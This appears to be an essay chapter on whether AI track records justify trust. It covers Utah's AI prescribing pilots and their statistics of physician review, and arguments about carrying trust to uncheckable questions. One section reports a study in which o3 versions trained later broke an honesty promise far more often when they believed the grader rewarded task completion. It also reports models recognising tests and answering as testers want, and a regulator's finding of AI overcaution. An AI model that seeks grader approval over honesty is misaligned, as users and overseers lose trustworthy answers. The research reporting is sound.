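Many results also come late. People take cholesterol drugs to prevent heart attacks that might otherwise happen years later, and by then the company will probably have replaced the AI that recommended the drug. The most serious errors may be so rare that a track record of ordinary length contains none.

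It is much quicker to ask a physician whether the AI's advice looks right. Utah is using such reviews to decide how much freedom to give an AI that prescribes drugs.

### How the acne pilot works

On 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults in Utah. Patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The company announced three stages of supervision, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

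| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone later | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a handover to a physician |

Other accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches the company's account on the two physicians and the monthly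 sample.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The state also requires the AI to miss no "hard stops", rules that block certain patients, such as anyone under 18 or pregnant. After a severe adverse event, physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

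This resembles the trusting strategy in the games that Han and colleagues studied, where a player checks every move at first and only some later. Reducing review also makes the business affordable. If a review takes three minutes and a physician's time costs $200 an hour, two reviews cost $20 per prescription, four times the monthly fee. Having one physician review a tenth of prescriptions costs an average of about $1 per prescription.

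### What 100 or 500 good results can rule out

By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error rule out error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. The rule applies only to problems that never occurred in the sample. If the AI reaches 95% agreement with five disagreements in 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%.

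A hundred cases also can't reliably separate a good system from a slightly worse one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% has about a 21% chance of falling below 95% in 100 cases, while one with a true rate of 92% has about an 18% chance of reaching 95%.

The evidence about hard stops may be even more limited, because it depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If ten of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, and the AI blocked all ten, that rules out only miss rates above about 26%. Even a rule that always works depends on the information it has, so it may not block patients who don't yet know they are pregnant.

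Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is far more than the first two stages will provide. But if that test only compared the AI's choices with physicians' choices on past cases, it couldn't show how patients would react to the AI's prescriptions, as treating live patients can.

How reassuring these limits are depends on how much harm an error causes. Suppose a wrong cream causes a week of irritation that a patient would pay $50 to avoid. An error rate of 3% would then cost an average of $1.50 per patient, which many people would accept for quick and cheap treatment. If an error instead caused harm valued at $1 million, even a rate of 0.6% would cost an average of $6,000 per patient. The company would need about 2 million prescriptions without such an error to show, with the same confidence, that the average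 cost was below $1.50.

The pilot therefore depends heavily on limiting the harm an error can do. The AI can choose only from low-risk drugs applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. This limit protects even the first patients, because it doesn't depend on how often the AI is right.

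But a short drug list can't limit the harm from a missed diagnosis. If the AI mistook an early skin cancer for acne, a mild cream could delay the right treatment. Nolla has patients check in weekly and refers those who aren't improving to a clinician, which should shorten some delays. The second stage also relies on harm being slow, since a patient may use the wrong cream for a week before anyone reviews the prescription, so it would be a poor arrangement for a drug that could kill someone on the first day.

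### The earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. The patient photographs the label or bottle. The AI checks a pharmacy database for newer prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The original terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

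| | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Drugs | 192 listed, for many conditions | A few skin treatments |
| Reviewed before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviewed afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients |
| Later sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the company's proposal | At least 95% |

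Renewing a prescription is usually easier than starting one, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. But errors in renewals can still do serious harm. The drugs in Doctronic's pilot include both vitamin supplements and blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding. Pooling the results for such different drugs can hide poor performance on the riskier ones.

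The state has since changed the rule for moving to the second phase. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, rather than 250 in total. Suppose one renewal in 20 is for a blood thinner. Under the old rule, the 250 would include about 12 of these, and 12 renewals without an error rule out only error rates above about 22%. Under the new rule, 250 blood thinner renewals without an error would rule out rates above about 1.2%.

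The change means the record will take much longer to build. Doctronic's list sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, the company needs 2,250 reviewed renewals before all nine can advance. The state also removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, shows how little evidence such a programme produces at first. Doctronic was still in the first phase, and the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measures of patient outcomes for later phases.

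Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to end the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement was "a controlled test" of safety and governance. The pilot is controlled in that the state limits what the AI may do, but its stages have no comparison group of similar patients treated only by physicians, so they can't show whether patients do better or worse with the AI.

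### Agreement with physicians and results for patients

Most of Doctronic's benchmarks measure agreement or convenience, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and how quickly the renewal reaches the pharmacy. The company must also report any harm it learns of, and it promised in its proposal to review clinical outcomes yearly. In a 12-month pilot, that review would come too late to guide the earlier phases.

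Nolla's conditions give more weight to outcomes, because a serious adverse event can stop the AI from advancing. Nolla's monthly reports to the state also include any results it has observed. But acne treatments often take two or three months to show their full effect, and the first stage can end after four weeks. Supervision may therefore loosen before anyone knows whether the first 100 patients' skin improved.

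Judging an AI by how often it agrees with physicians can make it look worse than it is. Suppose two creams work equally well, and each physician picks one at random. Two physicians would choose the same cream only half the time, though neither made a mistake. An AI that chose equally well would also agree with each of them only half the time.

For this reason, it helps to know how often physicians agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical board, reports early data from Doctronic's pilot in which clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but the AI could still make different and more harmful mistakes than clinicians do. Physicians and the AI could also agree because they share a mistaken belief about a treatment, and patients would be harmed as a result.

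An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. Suppose two AIs each disagree with physicians in 5% of cases. One refuses safe renewals, which takes up some of patients' time, while the other approves dangerous ones. Utah's regulators looked at this difference and found Doctronic's AI generally overcautious. In its own analyses, the company rated the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

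The agreement rate also depends on whether one compares diagnoses or treatment plans. Doctronic's application cites a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone visits in which the AI and the clinician had the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and matching treatment plans in 99.2%. So in at least 91 cases, their treatment plans matched even though their leading diagnoses differed. That may be harmless when two infections both call for rest, but the diagnosis matters if the patient gets worse and needs a different treatment.

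When experts reviewed cases in which the diagnoses differed, they judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. A simple agreement rate would have counted all of those against the AI. This is good evidence that a physician's opinion is an imperfect standard, though it relies on other experts' opinions rather than patient outcomes.

### Reviewers who stop looking

An agreement rate can rise because the AI improves or because the physicians reviewing it become less attentive. Suppose the AI gets 8% of prescriptions wrong, and physicians notice three-quarters of the errors. They disagree with 6% of prescriptions, so agreement is 94% and the AI fails the 95% test. If they notice only half, agreement rises to 96% and the AI passes.

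If only half of the errors are noticed, the limits from the rule of three also double, to about 6% after 100 prescriptions without a detected error and about 1.2% after 500.

Physicians may check less carefully after a run of clean results, as lawyers may with citations. Hearing that an AI is 96% accurate might make this worse. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment missed more errors when it expected few, though that doesn't show how physicians would behave.

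Having two physicians review each prescription helps most if they miss different errors. If each catches 70% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%. But if the 30% that each misses are errors that don't show in the photographs and questionnaire, both physicians will miss the same ones, and the second review won't catch any more.

The state could measure physicians' attention directly by adding known errors to the review queue. If physicians caught 14 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate would be about 70%, and regulators could adjust the results to account for missed errors. Reviewers would have to know that errors are sometimes planted, and someone would have to remove the false prescriptions before they reached a patient. Utah already has outside auditors review decision logs and test the AI's safeguards, and these auditors might be able to run the test.

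Utah published a draft law on 24 November 2026 that tries to define meaningful review of an AI's output. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider must evaluate the output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. The draft also lists five things that don't count as meaningful review. This would make it harder to call a quick click a review, though a physician who looks at every case individually can still miss errors.

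In the third stage, nobody reviews most prescriptions unless there is a problem. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten. Even if the sample contains one, catching it does not directly protect the other nine patients. Sampling can show over several months that an AI has become worse, but it is a poor way to catch an individual mistake.

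Physicians also review every reported side effect, which should catch some errors the sample misses. But this catches only harm that patients notice and report. A patient whose acne clears slowly on a second-best cream may assume the slow progress is normal.

### Asking a chatbot with no reviewer

Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't cover the company's free chatbot, which answers health questions. By the time of its application, the company had handled more than 14 million chats and was serving tens of thousands of people a day. Those chats alone aren't a track record, because the service is anonymous by default, which protects privacy but makes it hard to find out what happened to people later. Users who do report back may also be unrepresentative, because someone who became seriously ill might never return.

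A patient who asks a chatbot directly also loses several of the pilots' safeguards. Doctronic's renewal system verifies the prescription and works through a fixed set of questions. In an open conversation, the patient may have to decide what to mention, and a person without training may leave out the crucial fact, as with legal questions. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has all the facts, but only half the time when an important one is missing. If 30% of patients leave one out, it gives the right advice about 82% of the time.

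The study of 500 urgent-care visits is therefore limited evidence about advice in everyday use. It compared the AI's conclusions with clinicians', not with what patients understood or did next. Even if a chatbot correctly tells someone to see a doctor within a day, the person may still wait a week.

Patients also have trouble judging the answer by reading it. They can look up a maximum dose on a drug's label, but they usually can't tell whether a reassuring explanation of chest pain is sound. More explanation may not help, since in the experiment by Kim and colleagues it increased people's agreement with both right and wrong answers. That experiment used general factual questions, and people might be more careful about their own health, but they often know too little medicine to find an error.

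Official approval can give patients a further reason to trust an AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to advertise facts, such as that a state regulator authorised its pilot, but forbids it from implying that the state endorses the product. Under earlier terms, Doctronic needed the state's permission to mention its agreement in advertising. Authorisation means that the state considers the AI worth testing under supervision. It doesn't prove that the AI is safe or give patients a reason to trust medical chatbots in general.

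A patient can often check a chatbot's advice by paying for a physician's opinion. Doctronic charged $39 for a video visit at the time of its application. Suppose a physician catches 90% of wrong reassurances, and acting on one does an average of $20,000 worth of harm to a patient's health. The visit is then worth its price if more than about 0.2% of the chatbot's reassurances are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that threshold, a patient would need a record of almost 1,400 reassurances, all of them right.

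No patient will collect that many. Even a study of 500 such cases with no errors would rule out only error rates above about 0.6%. A person who relies on a chatbot alone to dismiss a potentially serious symptom therefore trusts it more than this evidence supports, even if the chatbot is very good. The same caution would be wasteful for minor problems. If a wrong answer about dry skin costs $50, the $39 visit is worthwhile only if the chatbot is wrong at least 87% of the time.

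But patients may rely on the chatbot to tell them which kind of problem they have. Someone who reads that a headache is only tension will see little reason to spend $39 on a second opinion, so wrong reassurance discourages the check that could reveal the mistake. Patients can partly avoid this by looking up a symptom's warning signs in an official guide before asking the chatbot, and seeing a clinician if they have any of them, regardless of the chatbot's answer.

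## Questions no one can check: does a good record elsewhere carry over?

A patient who doubts a chatbot can get a second opinion from a physician, but nobody can give a reliable one on whether a country should sign a treaty that restricts AI for thirty years. The results will come too late to help with the decision, and even then nobody will see what would have happened without the treaty. Business strategy has a milder form of this problem. If the shop owner opens a second shop on an AI's advice and the shop fails, the cause may have been bad advice or bad management.

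Ethical questions can be even harder to check. People disagree about how much the interests of future generations should count, and about what would make an answer correct. An AI can't build a track record on questions like these, so its only record comes from other questions.

### The proposal to carry trust over

When someone gives good advice about small matters, people ask them about large ones. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Forethought, suggests a similar approach for AI in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). Researchers would find methods of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then apply them where no answer is known, as in much of philosophy. AI has an advantage over human advisers here because researchers can control what it has seen. They can test it on thousands of questions whose answers it hasn't seen and keep the methods that do best.

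Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, similarly thinks that AI could earn trust on strategy through consistent results that people can verify. Gooen suggests tests such as forecasts, complex strategy games, and predictions of what particular experts would conclude after thinking a question through.

Finnveden also gives a political reason to start early. Before anyone knows which side of a dispute an AI will favour, both sides might agree on what would make its methods reliable. Once the AI has answered, the side it went against has a motive to deny that the methods work.

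By April 2026, Finnveden was stressing the dangers as well. In Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, he and Cotton-Barratt expect that AI will soon do much of the work of building research and forecasting tools, so useful ones will be easy to make. They think the hard part will be making the tools accurate where accuracy is difficult to verify, and getting people to trust the right ones.

Either part could fail without the other. A tool could steer people away from the truth in ways they never detect. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden give the example of a society that hands its future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreats ones that are. A mediocre tool could also win trust early and keep it, because people use tools they trust, trust tools that are widely used, and may ask the tool itself which tools are best.

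### What the inference requires

The argument for carrying trust over has several steps:

1. The AI has been right about nearly all the questions that people could check.
2. Those questions are similar enough to the ones that people can't check.
3. The same ability produces the AI's answers to both.
4. Training taught the AI to be right, and not merely to satisfy whoever was checking.
5. So the AI is probably right about the questions that people can't check.

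A longer track record helps only with step 1. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 checkable yes-or-no questions without an error, so its error rate on them is probably below 0.3%. Suppose also that a user thinks there is a 60% chance that steps 2 to 4 all hold, and that if they don't, the AI does no better than a coin toss on uncheckable questions. The user should then expect the AI to get about 80% of uncheckable questions right. After 100,000 answers without an error, the figure is still about 80%, because the AI would have built the same record whether or not steps 2 to 4 hold.

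By the earlier rule for unchecked use, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth acting on if the harm from a mistake is less than four times the benefit of a right answer. That may be true of opening a second shop, but the harm from an irreversible mistake in national policy could easily be far above that limit.

### Whether the checkable questions are a fair sample

Questions with known answers tend to be precise and to resolve soon, because someone had to be able to settle them, so they are not a random sample of all questions. Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy and philosophy. Work on understanding the world usually has worse feedback, fewer precise models, messier evidence and more political bias. An AI that excels at engineering could therefore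 be weak on policy.

The legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because AI models did worse on questions that take longer to check. If that pattern is general, an AI's record on checkable questions will overstate how well it does on questions no one can check.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses image recognition to show how far accuracy can vary. The best systems tend to score above 90% on test images. Yet when Alcorn and colleagues tested one system on vehicles rotated into unusual positions, it misidentified them in 97% of possible poses. It recognised a school bus from the usual angle with complete confidence, but called an overturned one a snowplough.

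Buijsman holds that believing such a system can still be reasonable if it is accurate on inputs similar to the one at hand. For example, it can be reasonable to rely on a driver-assistance system on a motorway even though it fails on overturned buses. The same standard makes it hard to carry trust over to the AI treaty. The treaty resembles past arms-control agreements in some ways, but none of them covered a technology that can help to improve itself, so a system's record on those agreements wouldn't show how well it handles that difference.

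People don't necessarily become more cautious when a question is unfamiliar. Buijsman cites experiments with a model that predicted house prices better than people did, but only for the types of houses in its training data. Users who didn't know how AI works relied on it more for the other types, where it did worse than people.

### Whether one ability produces both kinds of answer

The argument for a shared ability starts with the fact that the same model writes both the spreadsheet formula and the ethical advice. Gooen also points to programming. Tests measure whether code works, but AI has also become better at writing code that is simple, well documented and easy to fit into a larger program, so some skill seems to spread beyond what tests measure. But people can check these qualities even though they are hard to score. A programmer can look at code and see whether it is simple, and a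 team finds out within months whether it is easy to change.

Finnveden's own account of how AI forecasting could develop gives a reason to doubt that a good record carries over. AIs could write, answer and settle huge numbers of questions about tomorrow's news, so a forecasting system could learn patterns that nobody can put into words. For events up to a year away, there would be less data, so developers would have to find out which kinds of reasoning work well. For anything further off, Finnveden expects no results to train on, only human feedback. An AI might therefore predict tomorrow's news very well using an ability that doesn't help it predict events in 2050.

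For this reason, Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the lessons from shorter forecasts. If arguments from analogy do badly in one-year forecasts, we have some reason to distrust them in twenty-year forecasts too. But if the best one-year forecasts come from a 100,000-word set of instructions that nobody understands, we can't tell whether the instructions would still work over twenty years.

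An AI could also correctly predict every effect of raising the pension age and still be a poor guide to the ethical question of how much a tired 64-year-old's interests should count against a young taxpayer's. Its forecasting record supports only the factual part of its advice, so it makes sense to ask for that part separately.

AI can help with the rest in ways that people can check. Finnveden suggests giving it a lot of information about a person's views and having it search for contradictions. The person can see whether a contradiction is real, but removing it doesn't show which view was wrong.

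### Right answers or satisfied graders

Developers train many AI models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader rewards only right answers, a model whose goal is to be right behaves just like one whose goal is to score well, so people can't tell from a track record which goal a model has.

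Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader or its users by changing what it believes each prefers. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy tended to write in the style its own grader supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader over the users.

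The method works only if the grader and users want different things, because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

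They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more on average, while choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. In the invented documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about which mattered more.

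| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before seeing any of the documents, the later version broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case. It could behave honestly, but mostly did so when it believed honesty would earn a reward.

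These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the AI models that people use. The tasks mostly involved code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, the results show that step 4 can fail and that more training of this kind can make the failure worse.

An approval-seeking AI would do well on checkable questions, because correct answers win approval there. On a question of ethics or long-range strategy, approval may depend only on a person's impression of the answer, so the AI would aim to impress. It resembles the partner in Han and colleagues' games who cooperates until the checking stops. Forethought raises a similar worry about AI that does conceptual research. People are poor judges of whether an explanation clarifies something or merely feels satisfying, and training an AI on their approval could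 teach it to persuade them.

### Whether past accuracy can justify belief at all

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past accuracy alone can't justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable. Deep learning is the method behind today's leading AI models. Its overall record is no help, since nobody knows how many failed models researchers have discarded. A single model's test results aren't enough either, because training can produce many models that score equally well on a test but behave very differently in practice. In many fields, extreme cases are also too varied for any test to cover, yet common enough to keep coming up. Because scientists can't follow how a model reaches its outputs, they can rarely tell in advance when it will fail.

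Duede doesn't want scientists to abandon these models. A model's opacity doesn't matter when scientists can verify its output independently, as with a machine-checked proof. Duede also accepts that they can have good reason to believe a model is reliable. But the reasons must differ from those for trusting a thermometer, which works by well-understood physics, or a colleague, whom scientists presume to be honest and to follow good practice.

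The argument is weakest when new questions closely resemble old ones. The shop owner's next formula is probably much like the last twenty, so the results of those twenty are good evidence about it. The argument is much stronger when an AI has to answer unfamiliar kinds of questions, and carrying trust over means relying on it for those.

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true beliefs. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) applies this to degrees of confidence. Ferrario holds that someone's confidence in an AI is justified if their way of assessing AI systems tends to produce confidence that matches how trustworthy the systems are. Suppose two buyers are each 90% confident in the same tool, one after testing it on 50 past cases and the other after reading an advertisement.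 If tools that pass such tests usually turn out to be that good, and advertised tools often don't, only the buyer who tested the tool has justified confidence.

This partly answers Duede, because an assessment can draw on evidence besides past accuracy, such as explanations of the AI's outputs or a certificate from an outside auditor. But someone has to find out whether the assessment works, and on uncheckable questions nobody can compare people's confidence with the AI's actual trustworthiness. A reliabilist can answer that people may be justified without being able to show it. However, a government choosing between two AI advisers still needs to know which assessment to use.

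*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes a related objection to the theory that belief in a computer system's results is justified by how often the system produces true beliefs. It calls the theory a good starting point but unsatisfactory, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences, so the people responsible can't simply assume that the results are correct.

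### Records that take too long

Even if trust can carry over, there may be no time to earn it. An AI's forecasts about 2036 can't build a record until 2036, however many it makes. If its developer replaces it every year, nobody will still be using it by then. The world can also change in the meantime. Buijsman mentions systems that predicted product demand accurately until the pandemic changed what people bought.

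Some of the hardest questions concern AI itself, and Finnveden warns that AI may cause problems before it can give good advice about them. One response is to start early and build a record for an organisation or a method, which can outlast any single model. But this works only if the method contributes more to the results than the model does, and a new model could fail in ways the old one didn't.

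Another reply is that human experts have the same problem. Governments and companies already take strategic advice from people with no record of checked results, and Gooen expects that most prominent experts would refuse to be tested. The alternative to an AI adviser is usually one of these people. An AI that is right 65% of the time would be a better choice than a human strategist who is right 55% of the time, but nobody knows either figure for uncheckable questions. The comparison therefore shows that it is unfair to demand a checked record only from the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI is better.

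Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, compares deciding which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on with deciding which human experts to trust. People without the relevant knowledge often look at whether experts agree, or at what an expert would lose by being wrong. These signs work less well for AI, because an AI has no career to lose and agreement between two copies of the same model is hardly more evidence than one answer.

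When many people defer to a single AI, one mistake can also affect them all. Suppose 100 governments each ask a different adviser, and each adviser has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. About 20 governments get bad advice, and the others can learn from their failures. If all 100 get the same answer from one AI with the same error rate, there is a 20% chance that they all get bad advice. Human experts can also share mistakes, for instance because they had the same education, but their errors are rarely so uniform.

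Finnveden suggests that groups with different political loyalties could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. Convergence would be reassuring if the groups used different data and methods, but much less so if they all started from the same underlying model.

### Tests that come close

The most practical substitute for a long-range record is a set of forecasts that resolve soon. They can show whether an AI's probabilities are realistic, though this takes many forecasts. Even if an AI correctly gives each of 100 separate events a 70% chance, luck alone can make the number that happen vary between about 61 and 79.

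Researchers could see how an AI's performance changes as the forecasting horizon grows, though short forecasts can't show that it understands the distant future. If the methods that do best at one month also do best at six months and a year, there is some reason to use them for ten-year questions, but there is little reason if the ranking changes every time. Finnveden also wants one team to make AI advice as subtly misleading as possible while others try to notice. If people believe terrible one-year forecasts, they would probably believe terrible twenty-year ones, which they couldn't correct in time.

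Researchers can test longer-range forecasts by withholding answers that are already known. An AI that has seen nothing written after 2016 could forecast the following ten years, and researchers could score it immediately. Later information is hard to keep out, though, because web pages often change after publication. If an AI's real accuracy is 60% but leaks reveal the answer to one question in five, it will score 68%. Finnveden notes that Halawi and colleagues dealt with this by letting their forecasting system read only a few websites with reliable dates.

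Withheld answers can show that an AI is working something out and not just remembering it, but not that it would try equally hard to be right if nobody could check. A more revealing test would use questions that look uncheckable to the AI but whose answers the researchers know, such as the contents of an unopened archive. That would be difficult to arrange because models sometimes recognise a test and choose the answer they think the testers want, as Højmark and colleagues found.

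In a third approach, non-experts use an AI to help answer questions beyond their own knowledge, and experts then grade their answers. This tests whether people can use an AI well when they can't judge its answers directly, as is true for everyone on uncheckable questions. The share of the AI's wrong answers that people reject is more informative than their overall score. If the AI is right 80% of the time and they are right 79% of the time, they may simply be copying it.

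This method needs experts who know the answer, and their opinion is an imperfect standard, as in Utah's pilots. In ethics, where experts disagree about what makes an answer right, the grades would partly measure whether the AI shares the graders' views. Finnveden still recommends trying such methods on controversial topics, because success on technical questions may not carry over to them.

### Using AI where no one checks

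Companies and governments may not wait for these tests. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI first spread widely where people could verify its output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. They expect competition to push firms into using AI unchecked where its output is harder to verify.

In their model, firms use AI for a task when it costs less than a human worker. Verification is affordable when it costs less than someone is willing to pay for it. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups.

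| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe automation | Unchecked AI |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human work that others can verify | Human work that others can't verify |

Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of verifying an answer as the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result is known, divided by the expert's experience. Therefore, with the same expert, an answer that takes ten years to prove right or wrong costs about 3,650 times as much to verify as one that takes a day. They justify counting the whole wait by saying that experts who approve an answer are responsible for it until the result is known, not just while reading it. On this basis, they class most corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital as too expensive to verify.

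More computing power makes more tasks easy for AI, but the results that would show whether its answers were right don't arrive any sooner, so more tasks go unchecked. Checking may even become harder, because AI takes over the junior work through which people become experts. Using a second AI as the checker makes checking seem easier, but it may share the first one's blind spots.

A firm can profit from using AI advice without checking it, even when doing so is harmful overall. Suppose an AI's strategic advice saves a firm $1,000 but causes an average of $3,000 of harm, of which the firm bears only $600. A $700 check would prevent all the harm. The firm gains $400 without the check and $300 with it, so it skips the check. When everyone's losses are counted, the unchecked advice costs $2,000 more than it saves. A firm that checks anyway has higher costs than competitors that don't.

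These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, but there is less evidence for them. The paper's introduction describes the pattern of early adoption without giving data on how use varied with the difficulty of checking. The pattern fits what programmers told Stack Overflow, that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. But chat is a doubtful example, since people also ask chatbots about lawsuits, symptoms and moral choices, and can't verify those answers in seconds.

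Easy checking may also have encouraged adoption by making the tools better. Forethought attributes part of the success of AI coding tools to the clear evidence of what works in programming, which AI developers can use in training. Programmers may therefore have adopted AI early because it was unusually good at code, whether or not they cared about checking it themselves. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare tasks that AI does equally well but that differ in how hard they are to check.

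Some other parts of the argument have more support. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by a relative 16% in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with fewer people gaining experience, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at verifying AI.

Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms pay for more of the harm their AI causes. In the example, a firm that bore the full $3,000 would pay for the $700 check. But this works only if someone can prove that the advice was wrong and caused the loss. If a pension fund collapses in 2050 after following an AI's advice from 2026, its members would have to show that other advice would have done better. By then, the company that sold the AI may no longer exist.
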